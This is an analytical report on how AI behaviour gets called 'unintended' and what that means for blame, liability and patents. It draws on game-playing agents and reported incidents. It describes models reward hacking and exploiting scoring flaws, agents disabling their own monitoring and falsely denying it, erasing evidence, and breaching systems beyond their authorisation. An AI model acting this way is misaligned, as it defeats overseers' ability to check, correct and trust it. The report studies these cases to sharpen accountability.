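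OpenAI's agent was far more complicated, and its careful timing shows that it responded to the targets. Researchers could have tested whether it circled for the points by stopping the targets from reappearing and watching whether it left the lagoon, much as others moved the coin in CoinRun. OpenAI reported no such test, so the case supports only the claim that training selected the method.

### Hide-and-seek on moving boxes

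Wolf-Brenner takes the crate-surfing seekers as an example of a method that nobody could have grasped beforehand. *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes how it arose. At each step, the hiders earned 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite reward. Agents lost 10 points if they went too far outside the playing area. They earned nothing for touching the boxes and ramps.

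After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to get over the walls, and 10 million games later the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the area and locking them in place. The researchers expected this to be the last stage. But after 380 million games in all, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, use the ramp to climb onto the box, and ride the box to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along whether or not they were on the ground, and a box they were holding moved with them. The hiders then learned to lock the boxes before building.

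In a post about the experiment, OpenAI said its researchers had not known that the environment supported some of these strategies. They could not have specifically intended box surfing, but they did want to see what strategies competition would produce. They reported surfing as one of six stages, whereas they penalised agents for running too far away. So surfing fits what they generally intended, although Wolf-Brenner calls it unintended.

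Baker and colleagues write that their agents "intentionally change their environment to suit their needs". Their description of the software gives some reason to doubt this. Each agent had one network that chose actions and another that predicted future reward. The second helped to adjust the first during training, but the agents acted without it afterwards. Surfing was compared with other methods over hundreds of millions of games, and a seeker did not need to repeat that comparison in order to surf.

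The agents also had trouble applying their skills to new tasks, such as building something to a plan. They did better than untrained agents on many of these tasks, but not by much. According to OpenAI's post, the agents clearly could move objects precisely, since they built shelters, but they could not use this skill in other settings after a small amount of further training. A person who moves boxes to block a doorway can usually move them for other reasons too.

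However, seekers had to adapt their surfing to each game, because the rooms, boxes and numbers of players varied. A seeker had to find a box, bring it to the right ramp and steer towards the hiders. The network that chose its actions might itself have represented what surfing leads to, even without the separate predictor. The evidence supports the claim that training selected a flexible method, but it does not establish that seekers used the method intentionally.

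### How AlphaGo chose Move 37

AlphaGo kept its predictor of results and used it during play. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the program's parts. It appeared about six weeks before the match against Lee Sedol, so it covers an earlier version, but Hassabis describes the program that played Lee in much the same way.

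| Part of the program | What it learned from | What it did during a game |
|---|---|---|
| Move predictor | 30 million positions from human games | Suggested moves worth examining |
| Fast move predictor | Positions from human games | Played imagined games quickly to the end |
| Value network | 30 million positions from games of self-play | Estimated the result from a given position |

A fourth network learned by playing against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end. It beat the move predictor in more than 80% of games. AlphaGo used it to produce the games that trained the value network, but not to suggest moves. Silver and colleagues found that the move predictor, trained on human games, was better at suggesting moves, presumably because people consider a wider range of promising moves.

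To choose a move, AlphaGo explored a tree of possible continuations. It ran a large number of simulations from the current position, and at each turn within a simulation it took the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of the earlier simulations that went through that move, P is the probability the predictor gave it, and N is the number of times the search had already tried it. When a simulation reached a new position, the program evaluated it with the value network and also used the fast predictor to play the game out. It combined the two results to update Q for every move along the path. When time ran out, it played the move it had tried most often.

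The predictor therefore strongly influenced where the search looked first. Suppose it gives one move a probability of 0.3 and another a probability of 0.0001. Before the search has tried either, the bonus u is 3,000 times larger for the likely move. If the search tries the likely move 2,999 times and never tries the other, the bonuses become equal, because 0.3 / 3,000 = 0.0001. From then on, the search will try the unlikely move often only if its results are good.

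In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey (2017) infers that Move 37 must have had a very high Q to overcome its very low P. Bailey argues that AlphaGo must have discovered the move's value in self-play, because the fast predictor had learned only from human games. This is partly right, since self-play taught the value network what a promising position looks like. But Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, so the position before Move 37 was almost certainly not among the 30 million the value network trained on. AlphaGo had to look at what might follow from the move and compare it with the alternatives during that game.

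Move 37 is therefore the best example here of a method that the system itself chose. Even someone who denies that machines have intentions can accept that the program compared possible moves during the game, and that its estimates of the result determined which one it played.

It is less clear whether AlphaGo chose the move for any purpose beyond winning. Hassabis says that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where the program needed it, and calls this "incredible foresight". But the value network gives only one number for a position, with no account of how the game will be won, so AlphaGo could have rated the position highly without expecting the stone to play that role. The search is good evidence that AlphaGo played the move as a means to winning, but not that it intended the stone's later role.

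The designers did not choose the move, and they might not have found it by examining the finished program. Bailey points out that a second copy of AlphaGo, trained in the same way, might have made a different move, because both training and search involved chance. Even the copy that played Lee might have chosen differently if its search had not examined the move.

A program can also search during a game using standards that people gave it. In MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019), David Silver describes the chess program Stockfish as having a sophisticated search built around human judgments of which positions are good. If that version of Stockfish made a surprising move, the program would still have selected it during the game, but by a standard that people supplied. AlphaGo's designers supplied much less, because they rewarded only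 the final result and the program had to learn through self-play which positions lead to it.

### What one in 10,000 measured

Google's 1 in 10,000 figure for Move 37 estimates how likely a human was to play the move, not the chance that it would work. People sometimes repeat it as if it showed how risky or improbable the move was for AlphaGo, but AlphaGo rated the move the best available. Wolf-Brenner attributes the estimate to AlphaGo itself, which fits how the program worked, since its move predictor estimated how likely people were to play each move.

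If so, the figure also suggests how much the search contributed. A program that picked moves at random in proportion to the predictor's probabilities would have played Move 37 about once in 10,000 such positions, whereas AlphaGo ranked it first after searching.

The estimate is also less precise than it looks. The published version of the predictor guessed the human player's actual move a record 57% of the time, but that is weak evidence of its accuracy on very rare moves. Humans do play such moves. Google gave the same odds for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which led to his only win of the match.

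### When a system can tell what people want

AlphaGo had no information about whether its designers would like Move 37. Language models can often work out what people would object to, because users describe what they want in words and the models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

In its 2025 report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that OpenAI's model o3 tried to exploit flaws in the scoring or set-up in 39 of 128 attempts (about 30%) at a group of AI research tasks. On a larger and more varied set of software tasks, it did so in 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%). METR suggested that the rates differed because models could usually see the whole scoring program in the research tasks. In one case, o3 was asked to write a fast program but submitted an answer that the scoring program had already worked out.

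After o3 exploited a flaw in this way, METR asked it whether its behaviour matched the user's intentions. It answered "no" all ten times.

Exploiting a loophole specific to one task is unlikely to be a habit o3 learned in training. Training may well have given o3 a tendency to look for loopholes, but the model had to find this one while working on the task. This supports the view that o3 chose the method, as AlphaGo did.

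The ten answers also make it less likely that o3 innocently misunderstood the request, like the person who made a ham sandwich for a vegetarian. But they do not show that o3 thought about the user's wishes before it acted. Someone who is asked "Is that really what she wanted?" may realize only then that it isn't. The question may also suggest that something is wrong. Researchers could check for this by asking the same question about honest solutions. If a model answered "no" to those as well, its answers would be useless as evidence.

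### How far a model's account of itself counts

Another 2025 study gives a reason to be careful with such answers. Researchers at Anthropic traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of internal steps calculated the approximate size of the answer. Another calculated the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

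The model didn't use the school method, so it cannot have used it intentionally. It used the other method, but there is no sign that it knew this, so on Anscombe's account it did not use that method intentionally either. At most, the model intentionally added the numbers. People are often in the same position. They can say that 6 and 9 make 15, but not how their brains retrieved the answer.

The researchers think the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but learned to add by having to produce correct answers directly. An explanation that sounds right may therefore have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

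Written reasoning is better evidence when the model needs it to do the task. METR (2025) found that when a model had to reason in writing to use a clue to the answer, an automated monitor could almost always tell from the reasoning that it had used one. Monitoring was also more reliable for more complex reasoning. Written reasoning is weaker evidence for a task like adding two small numbers, which the model can do without writing anything down.

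If a model writes out a plan to exploit a loophole, needs to work through the details to make it succeed, and then carries it out, that is strong evidence that it chose the method as a means. If the reasoning also mentions that the user would disapprove, the model probably knew this at the time. The absence of such reasoning is much weaker evidence that the model lacked the intention or the knowledge, since it might have done the relevant thinking without writing it down. When a model can do a task without written reasoning, researchers have to rely more on changing the circumstances and seeing what it does.

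### Agents that knew their instructions

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a later study, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that agents working inside these companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small rogue deployment, a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. This is a judgment about what the agents might do, so individual incidents are better evidence of how they choose their methods.

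Futurism reports that an Anthropic agent used a loophole even though the person who set the task had told it not to cheat or use workarounds. Futurism comments that the model decided to do this "all on its own". The agent had received the instruction, but it may not have classed this loophole as cheating. People make the same mistake, sometimes when it benefits them. Showing that the agent knew its user would object would require evidence that it recognized that the instruction applied to the loophole.

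In the other incident, someone told an internal OpenAI model to use certain software for a task. The model reached its conclusion without the software, then added code that erased the evidence of how it had done so. Concealment is more revealing than disobedience, because there is usually no reason to hide something unless someone would object to it. But training can also produce a habit of concealment. If the people scoring a model's work mark it down for the shortcuts they notice, they reward the ones they miss, and the model may learn to hide shortcuts without representing anyone's disapproval. A model that erased its traces only when they revealed something forbidden would be a much clearer case of knowing concealment.

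In October 2026, OpenAI published accounts of two incidents in which its agents weakened its safety monitoring. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the agents took routine instructions as permission to do this, and that one of them later denied having done it. *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the agents were working on internal coding tasks and that OpenAI did not rate the incidents among its most severe. The reason for the behaviour is still unknown (Zorz, *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, 2026). OpenAI suggested that the agents might have been over-persistent in a "benign" way, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

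Nobody at OpenAI intended a routine instruction to permit this method. The agents seem to have settled on it while working, since the instructions did not ask for it. Training may have contributed a general tendency to push past obstacles.

It is harder to say whether the agents knew that OpenAI would object. Suppose a householder tells a builder to move anything in the way, and the builder unplugs a security camera. He unplugs it intentionally. If he thinks the instruction covers the camera, he has misunderstood the householder, as Christiano's AI did when it bought apples. He then has no reason to deny unplugging the camera when the householder asks.

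The false denial is therefore evidence against an honest misreading in one of OpenAI's two cases. But Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it did addition when it had nothing to hide, and the OpenAI agent may also have been wrong about what it had done. It would help to know whether the agent still had a record of its actions when it answered, and whether it falsely denies harmless steps just as often. If it had the record and was accurate about everything else, the best explanation for the denial would be that it knew OpenAI would object.

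## What calling behaviour unintended does to blame and liability

When an AI company says that its agent did something unintended, the company may mean that it did not foresee the method or that it did not want the agent to use it. The company may also be suggesting that nobody is to blame.

A statement by OpenAI shows how easily these meanings can be confused. In September 2026, the company explained why it had not told the public that its agents had been editing DseWiki, a German-language coding forum. Researchers had traced the edits back to mid-May, and the agents had reportedly made over 15,000 of them. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reprints the statement, in which OpenAI wrote that it had seen "early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways" before July, when its agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI considered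 the wiki edits a similar case of misalignment, which Fortune (2026) explains as an AI system failing to follow human intentions.

"Unintended" makes better sense here if it means that OpenAI did not want its agents to do this, rather than that it did not foresee it. The first edits may have surprised OpenAI, but a company that has seen early signs of a behaviour can't be wholly surprised by more of it. Not wanting the behaviour is a much weaker excuse than not foreseeing it. A man who knows that his dog bites is still responsible if he leaves the gate open and it bites the postman, even though he did not want that to happen.

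OpenAI wrote that it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question" and that the field had no clear standard for reporting it. It did not write that nobody was to blame, but readers who already think of the edits as a surprise may conclude that they call for more research and that nobody needs to answer for them. According to Fortune, unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the edits for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. If the employees are right, the silence was deliberate, and the fact that the edits were unintended does not answer a complaint about it.

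Daniel Ellsberg made a similar complaint in 1972 about how Americans explained the Vietnam War. Many believed that their presidents had stumbled into a quagmire, one small step at a time. Ellsberg found that advisers had told those presidents in detail how badly things might go. None of the presidents wanted that outcome, but they went ahead knowing it was likely, and the quagmire explanation spared them from having to defend that choice.

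### Blaming people and blaming machines

People do not always accept "I didn't mean to", even when it is true. In 2003, Joshua Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a story. In one version, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and the environment suffers. Of those who read this version, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. The other version replaced "harm" with "help", and only 23% of its readers said he helped the environment intentionally.

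The chairman foresees the side effect and is indifferent to it in both versions. So when people decide whether someone caused a side effect intentionally, they seem to consider how bad it was. A company that foresees harm from its system and carries on may truthfully say that it did not aim at the harm, but most of the public may still say that it caused the harm intentionally. The comparison is not exact, because the chairman knows for certain what will happen and a company usually knows only of a risk.

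Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer (2021) asked whether people attribute guilty states of mind to machines as well. They gave 513 people a story in which a human, a group or an AI-controlled robot knowingly runs a risk of serious harm, and the harm either happens or does not. Participants gave all three fairly similar ratings for wrongness, blame, knowledge of the risk and desire to do harm. They could also say that the robot "knew" only in a metaphorical sense, but they were mostly unwilling to do so.

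Oddly, people blamed the robot less when the harm happened than when it did not. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once someone has been hurt, people become wary of excusing the humans behind the robot. In another of their experiments, 347 participants read about an AI system that risked poisoning people with a new fertiliser. The more sophisticated the system seemed, the more blame participants shifted to it from its user. So a company that says its agent acted on its own may reduce its own share of the blame, whether or not it means to.

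César Hidalgo and colleagues compared judgments of humans and machines on a larger scale in *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021). Close to 6,000 Americans judged more than 80 scenarios, each with either a person or a machine in the main role. In one, a tsunami is approaching a town, and a politician or an algorithm tries to evacuate everyone, with only a 50% chance of success. When the evacuation failed, people judged the algorithm more harshly than the politician. Across the scenarios, people tended to judge humans by their intentions and machines by outcomes. This is in tension with Stuart and Kneer's odd result, but the studies used different scenarios and asked different questions. People can think an action was wrong without thinking that a machine deserves blame for it.

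If people do judge humans more by intention than they judge AI systems, calling a harm unintended should help the reputation of the people who built the system but do little for that of the system itself.

### Asking for profit and getting a lie

The builders' own intentions may depend on how they can give instructions. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this with dice in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants saw ten die rolls in private and earned one US cent for each spot they reported. An honest person would earn 35 cents on average, and someone who reported ten sixes would earn 60.

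In a study of 597 people, some reported the rolls themselves and the others had to instruct a machine to report them. In a second study, of 801 people, those offered a machine could choose whether to use it, and the results for those who used it were nearly the same as in the first study.

| Who reported, and how | What the participant had to do | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Report each roll | About 95% |
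| A machine, by explicit rules | State which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine, by examples | Choose one of three sets of sample reports to train it on | About 50% |
| A machine, by a broad goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Someone who writes the rule "if the die shows one, report six" has a specific intention to lie about that roll. Turning the dial to "maximize profit" requires only a general intention to earn as much as possible, and the participant never has to picture a false report, let alone order one. Köbis and colleagues assigned people to these methods at random, so the fall in honesty from 75% to 15% implies that at least 60% of people would not have written a dishonest rule but would turn the dial away from accuracy.

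The comparison is a little unfair to the people with the dial, because the researchers counted any setting short of full accuracy as dishonest. Someone who moved it one notch may not have considered that lying. But the main results also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

These participants could hardly call the lies unanticipated, because the die had already landed and false reports were the only way to earn more. A real business has many honest ways to raise its profits, which makes it easier to set a broad goal innocently and also easier to use one as an excuse. Köbis and colleagues mention ride-sharing algorithms, set to maximise profit, that urged drivers to relocate so that prices would surge. A manager who set that goal could later say they had only asked for profit, whether they had hoped for this result, expected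 it with regret, or taken care not to ask.

Deniability does not explain all of the drop in honesty. Honesty also fell from 95% to 75% among people who had to spell out each lie in a rule, a drop the researchers had not expected. And when 390 people wrote instructions in their own words, and could have been as vague as they liked, only about 25% of the instructions asked for cheating by the writers' own account, about the same share as with explicit rules. A broad goal seems to increase cheating most when somebody else has worded it.

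Who receives the request also matters. The researchers passed the written instructions to 975 people and to GPT-4. When an instruction asked for full cheating, about half of the people refused, even though they would have earned more by complying. GPT-4 nearly always complied, and three other language models of the time behaved much the same way. A human assistant who objects to a method protects the person giving the orders, just as the gardener who knows about flower beds protects the householder, and people lose that protection when they delegate to a compliant machine.

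### A court that looked into the programmer's mind

In 2017, staff at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, forgot to update some passwords. The exchange's own trading program stopped receiving outside prices, leaving very few offers to buy or sell on the exchange. The exchange then automatically closed the positions of some customers who had been trading with borrowed money. These customers had to buy ether, a cryptocurrency, and a trading program owned by the company B2C2 was offering it at about 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

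Quoine argued that the contracts were void because its customers had made a mistake about the price. Under the law the court applied, whether the mistake made the contracts void depended on what the other side knew about it. But two programs had made the contracts, and nobody at B2C2 knew about the contracts at the time.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), most of the judges in Singapore's Court of Appeal looked instead at what B2C2's programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had set the price of 10 bitcoin as a fail-safe for when the program lacked enough market data. The judges found that he had not set it believing that someone would one day trade at that price by mistake, so B2C2 won. Lord Mance dissented. He thought the court should ask what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and that such a trader would have seen at once that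 something had gone badly wrong.

The programmer had foreseen the price but not the circumstances in which anyone would pay it. The majority could examine what he had in mind because he had written the rule that the program followed. The designers of a system that learns its own policy may never have thought about the method it uses. If B2C2had trained a system to make money and the system had learned to exploit broken exchanges, the court would have found that the programmers had no such method in mind. A test based on what programmers knew therefore most favours those who know least about what they have built.

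### Objective standards for risky agents

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, hold that current AI programs do not have intentions in the way that humans do. If liability requires an intention, a company could escape it by using a program for work that a person used to do. Ayres and Balkin want to close this gap, and argue that nobody should owe less care because they have replaced a human agent with an AI.

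They propose two remedies that judges already use for people and companies. Where a legal rule requires intention, judges could presume that the AI intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it did. Alternatively, judges could ignore intention and ask whether the people who designed, trained or used the system took reasonable care. Either way, people and companies bear the liability.

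The law sometimes requires proof of what a person actually had in mind, and Ayres and Balkin think the best reason for this is to protect freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that someone accused of making threats understood that the words might be taken as threatening. Without that protection, cautious people might not say things they had a right to say. This reason does not apply to a language model, which has no such freedom to protect and won't censor itself out of fear of a lawsuit.

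Ayres and Balkin's main example is a language model that invents a list of crimes and attributes them to a real person. In American law, public figures who sue for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth. That test makes no sense for a program without intentions. Ayres and Balkin would treat the model as a product and ask whether its designers were negligent. Users have intentions, so someone who asks a model for damaging claims about a public figure, whether or not they are true, and then publishes them would meet the test of knowledge or recklessness.

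The proposal depends on whether a method was foreseeable. Like whether an act is intentional, that depends on how one describes it. OpenAI could not have foreseen that its agents would edit that forum in those particular ways, but it could more easily have foreseen that agents with internet access might write to websites they weren't supposed to change. Courts faced this problem in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole under a tent with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. Nobody could have expected the explosion, but a burn from a lamp was easy to foresee, and the House of Lords held that this was enough for liability.

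If judges treat AI in the same way, an unforeseen method will not excuse an AI's designers when the kind of harm was predictable. It may still excuse them if the kind of harm was also new. The more general the description of predictable harm a court accepts, the more harms designers will be responsible for. A description as broad as "it might do something harmful" would cover every harm.

### Intentional for some purposes

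In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay take a similar view of what intention does in law, but they object to dismissing the question because machines have no minds. They point out that judges have never needed direct access to anyone's thoughts. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and then said he had been joking. The court held him to it because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously. Judges also convict companies of crimes that require a guilty mind by attributing employees' mental states to the company.

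Gervais and Nay would therefore let judges treat what an AI does as intentional for the purposes of one area of law and not another. They suggest weighing five factors:

- how far the system chose its own means
- whether it kept to its goal in the face of obstacles
- whether its makers designed it to win people's trust
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- how risky the setting is

A system might meet the standard in a claim for damages but not in a criminal trial.

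The researchers tested the first two factors. In 50 trials, they told an agent to build a web server with a login system, then sabotaged the work with missing software, blocked permissions and corrupted files. The agent sometimes gave up but never switched to a different goal. In 100 other sessions, two agents negotiated over a software licence. The agents invented budget limits and costs, although their instructions didn't mention bluffing. Under the law of agency, someone who gives an agent a broad task is generally bound by false statements the agent makes within its authority. A firm whose AI gets a good price by bluffing could not escape the consequences by saying that it had only asked for the best terms.

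Only some of the factors point to intention in the sense of a commitment that guides planning. Choosing means and keeping to a goal are at least signs of it. But a system is no more likely to have intended something because nobody can explain why it did it, or because it works in a hospital. Those two factors are reasons to make someone pay. Gervais and Nay themselves say that the factors justify a legal label and do not establish what the machine really intends. Their disagreement with Ayres and Balkin is smaller in practice than it sounds, because both proposals hold people and companies responsible. The main benefit Gervais and Nay claim for their proposal is that designers, sellers and users could no longer use the machine's independence as an excuse.

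### Risks that nobody aimed at

Gervais and Nay do not want courts to find an AI guilty of a crime, because nobody can meaningfully punish it. They would look instead at the decision to release it. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, people are reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. They are negligent if they should have been aware of such a risk but were not. Neither recklessness nor negligence requires that anyone wanted the harm or knew how it would happen.

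Suppose two companies release the same trading system, and it manipulates a market in a way neither had imagined. Both could truthfully call the manipulation unintended, but they may be at fault in different ways. One company's engineers had seen the system try something similar in testing and released it anyway, which looks reckless. The other company never tested it, which may be negligent if a careful company would have. If its managers strongly suspected what a test would show and avoided one for that reason, courts may treat them as if they had known, under a doctrine called wilful blindness.

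The same could be true of OpenAI in Australia. In June 2026, one of its agents gained unauthorised access to a data portal of Medicare, the national health scheme. Medicare manages the data of over 27 million people, according to VicNews' *An OpenAI agent hacked Medicare. Will anyone be held responsible?* (2026). OpenAI apologised in September. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), the company called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident" and said it happened while OpenAI was training an internal model without the same safeguards as its public products.

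These two remarks support different conclusions about blame. If the incident was truly new, OpenAI had less reason to expect it. But somebody chose to run a powerful model with fewer safeguards, and a court could ask whether that choice was reasonable. Some experts already think OpenAI should face charges, according to Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). Australian courts would apply their own definitions of any offence, but whether OpenAI was reckless would still depend largely on what its staff knew by June, which the apology does not settle.

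### Credit for an invention

Designers want to avoid blame for what their systems find, but they may also want credit for it. Under American patent law, only a person who conceives an invention can be its inventor, and judges define conception as forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. In *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr* (1994), a federal appeals court distinguished a particular solution to a problem from "a general goal or research plan". In this report's terms, an inventor needs the specific idea and not just the general one, so someone who asks a system for a molecule that blocks a certain protein has not yet conceived the molecule.

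The same court held in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that an AI system cannot be an inventor. In February 2024, the US Patent and Trademark Office issued guidance on inventions made with AI. Under that guidance, the Office used the courts' test for joint inventors to decide whether a person had contributed significantly to the invention. In November 2025, the Office replaced it with guidance that treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment, and applies the ordinary standard of conception to the people who use them. The new guidance keeps the joint-inventor test for cases with more than one human inventor.

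An invention that nobody conceived cannot be patented, which creates a difficulty when people first meet the complete idea in a machine's output. Courts have accepted that in unpredictable fields, such as isolating a gene, scientists may not be able to conceive an invention until their experiment has succeeded. By analogy, a chemist who works out why a molecule proposed by a system should bind, and confirms that it does, might conceive it at that point. But under the 2024 guidance, merely recognising the value of an AI's output was not necessarily enough.

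A company can therefore be liable for a method that it could not patent. The two outcomes are consistent. Patents reward someone for a particular idea, so it matters whether they had it. Negligence law protects other people from risks, and someone can create a risk without knowing what form it will take.

### What the EU AI Act means by "intended"

The European Union's AI Act (2024) uses "intended" in a narrower sense than most philosophers do. It defines a system's *intended purpose* as the use its provider intends, as specified in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. The definition covers what a system is for, not the methods it uses. According to the Act's introductory text, a system's own objectives may differ from its intended purpose.

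The Act pairs this with *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which means using a system outside its intended purpose in a way that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. If a landlord ranks tenants with software sold for ranking job applications, that could be foreseeable misuse.

The EU AI Act's terms "intended purpose" and "reasonably foreseeable misuse" do not quite describe an AI that finds a surprising method while doing the job it is for. If hiring software starts ranking applicants by their postcode, the employer has not misused it. But providers of high-risk systems must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the system as intended, so this duty covers the postcode method if the provider could reasonably have foreseen it. The Act also bans certain manipulative systems that have either "the objective, or the effect" of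 seriously distorting people's behaviour, so a provider cannot defend itself just by showing that nobody intended the manipulation.

### Reports that separate the questions

Incident reports might be clearer if companies stated separately what they had foreseen, what they had wanted and what the system had selected. For example, OpenAI again called its agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face breach unintended, according to Fortune (2026). But it also acknowledged that some early signals could, with hindsight, have led it to respond sooner, which concerns what it could have foreseen.

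Its investigation also found that in one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environment when the tools they were supposed to use did not work. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that training sometimes rewarded these "unintended methods". One agent that was asked to recreate a program exploited a weakness to reach the original, copied the answer and received a reward for completing the task. OpenAI did not want agents to do this, so "unintended" is accurate in that sense, but the word is misleading about the training, because the reward OpenAI had set up favoured the behaviour.

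Describing what the system selected also helps to separate means from side effects. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) mentions an agent that made "unintended system modifications" to a user's computer and left it unusable. The user, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, had asked the agent only to connect to the machine. By his account, it went on to upgrade the software and edit the computer's startup settings. The agent seems to have chosen the upgrade, but nothing suggests that it was trying to break the machine.

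Companies will often find it hard to say what a system selected, because they need evidence that distinguishes a choice from a habit. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends looking at an agent's written reasoning, citing an OpenAI agent whose reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on a programming test by skipping some of the checks. A company could also write "we do not know" in its report, which would be more informative than "unintended".

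It is easier to establish what a company foresaw, but the company has more reason to leave it out, because admitting that staff had seen a behaviour before could help to prove recklessness. If regulators required companies to disclose what they foresaw, some might look less hard for early signs. The doctrine of wilful blindness would discourage this only where a company already had strong suspicions. In other cases, regulators would have to require companies to test for the behaviour as well as report it.
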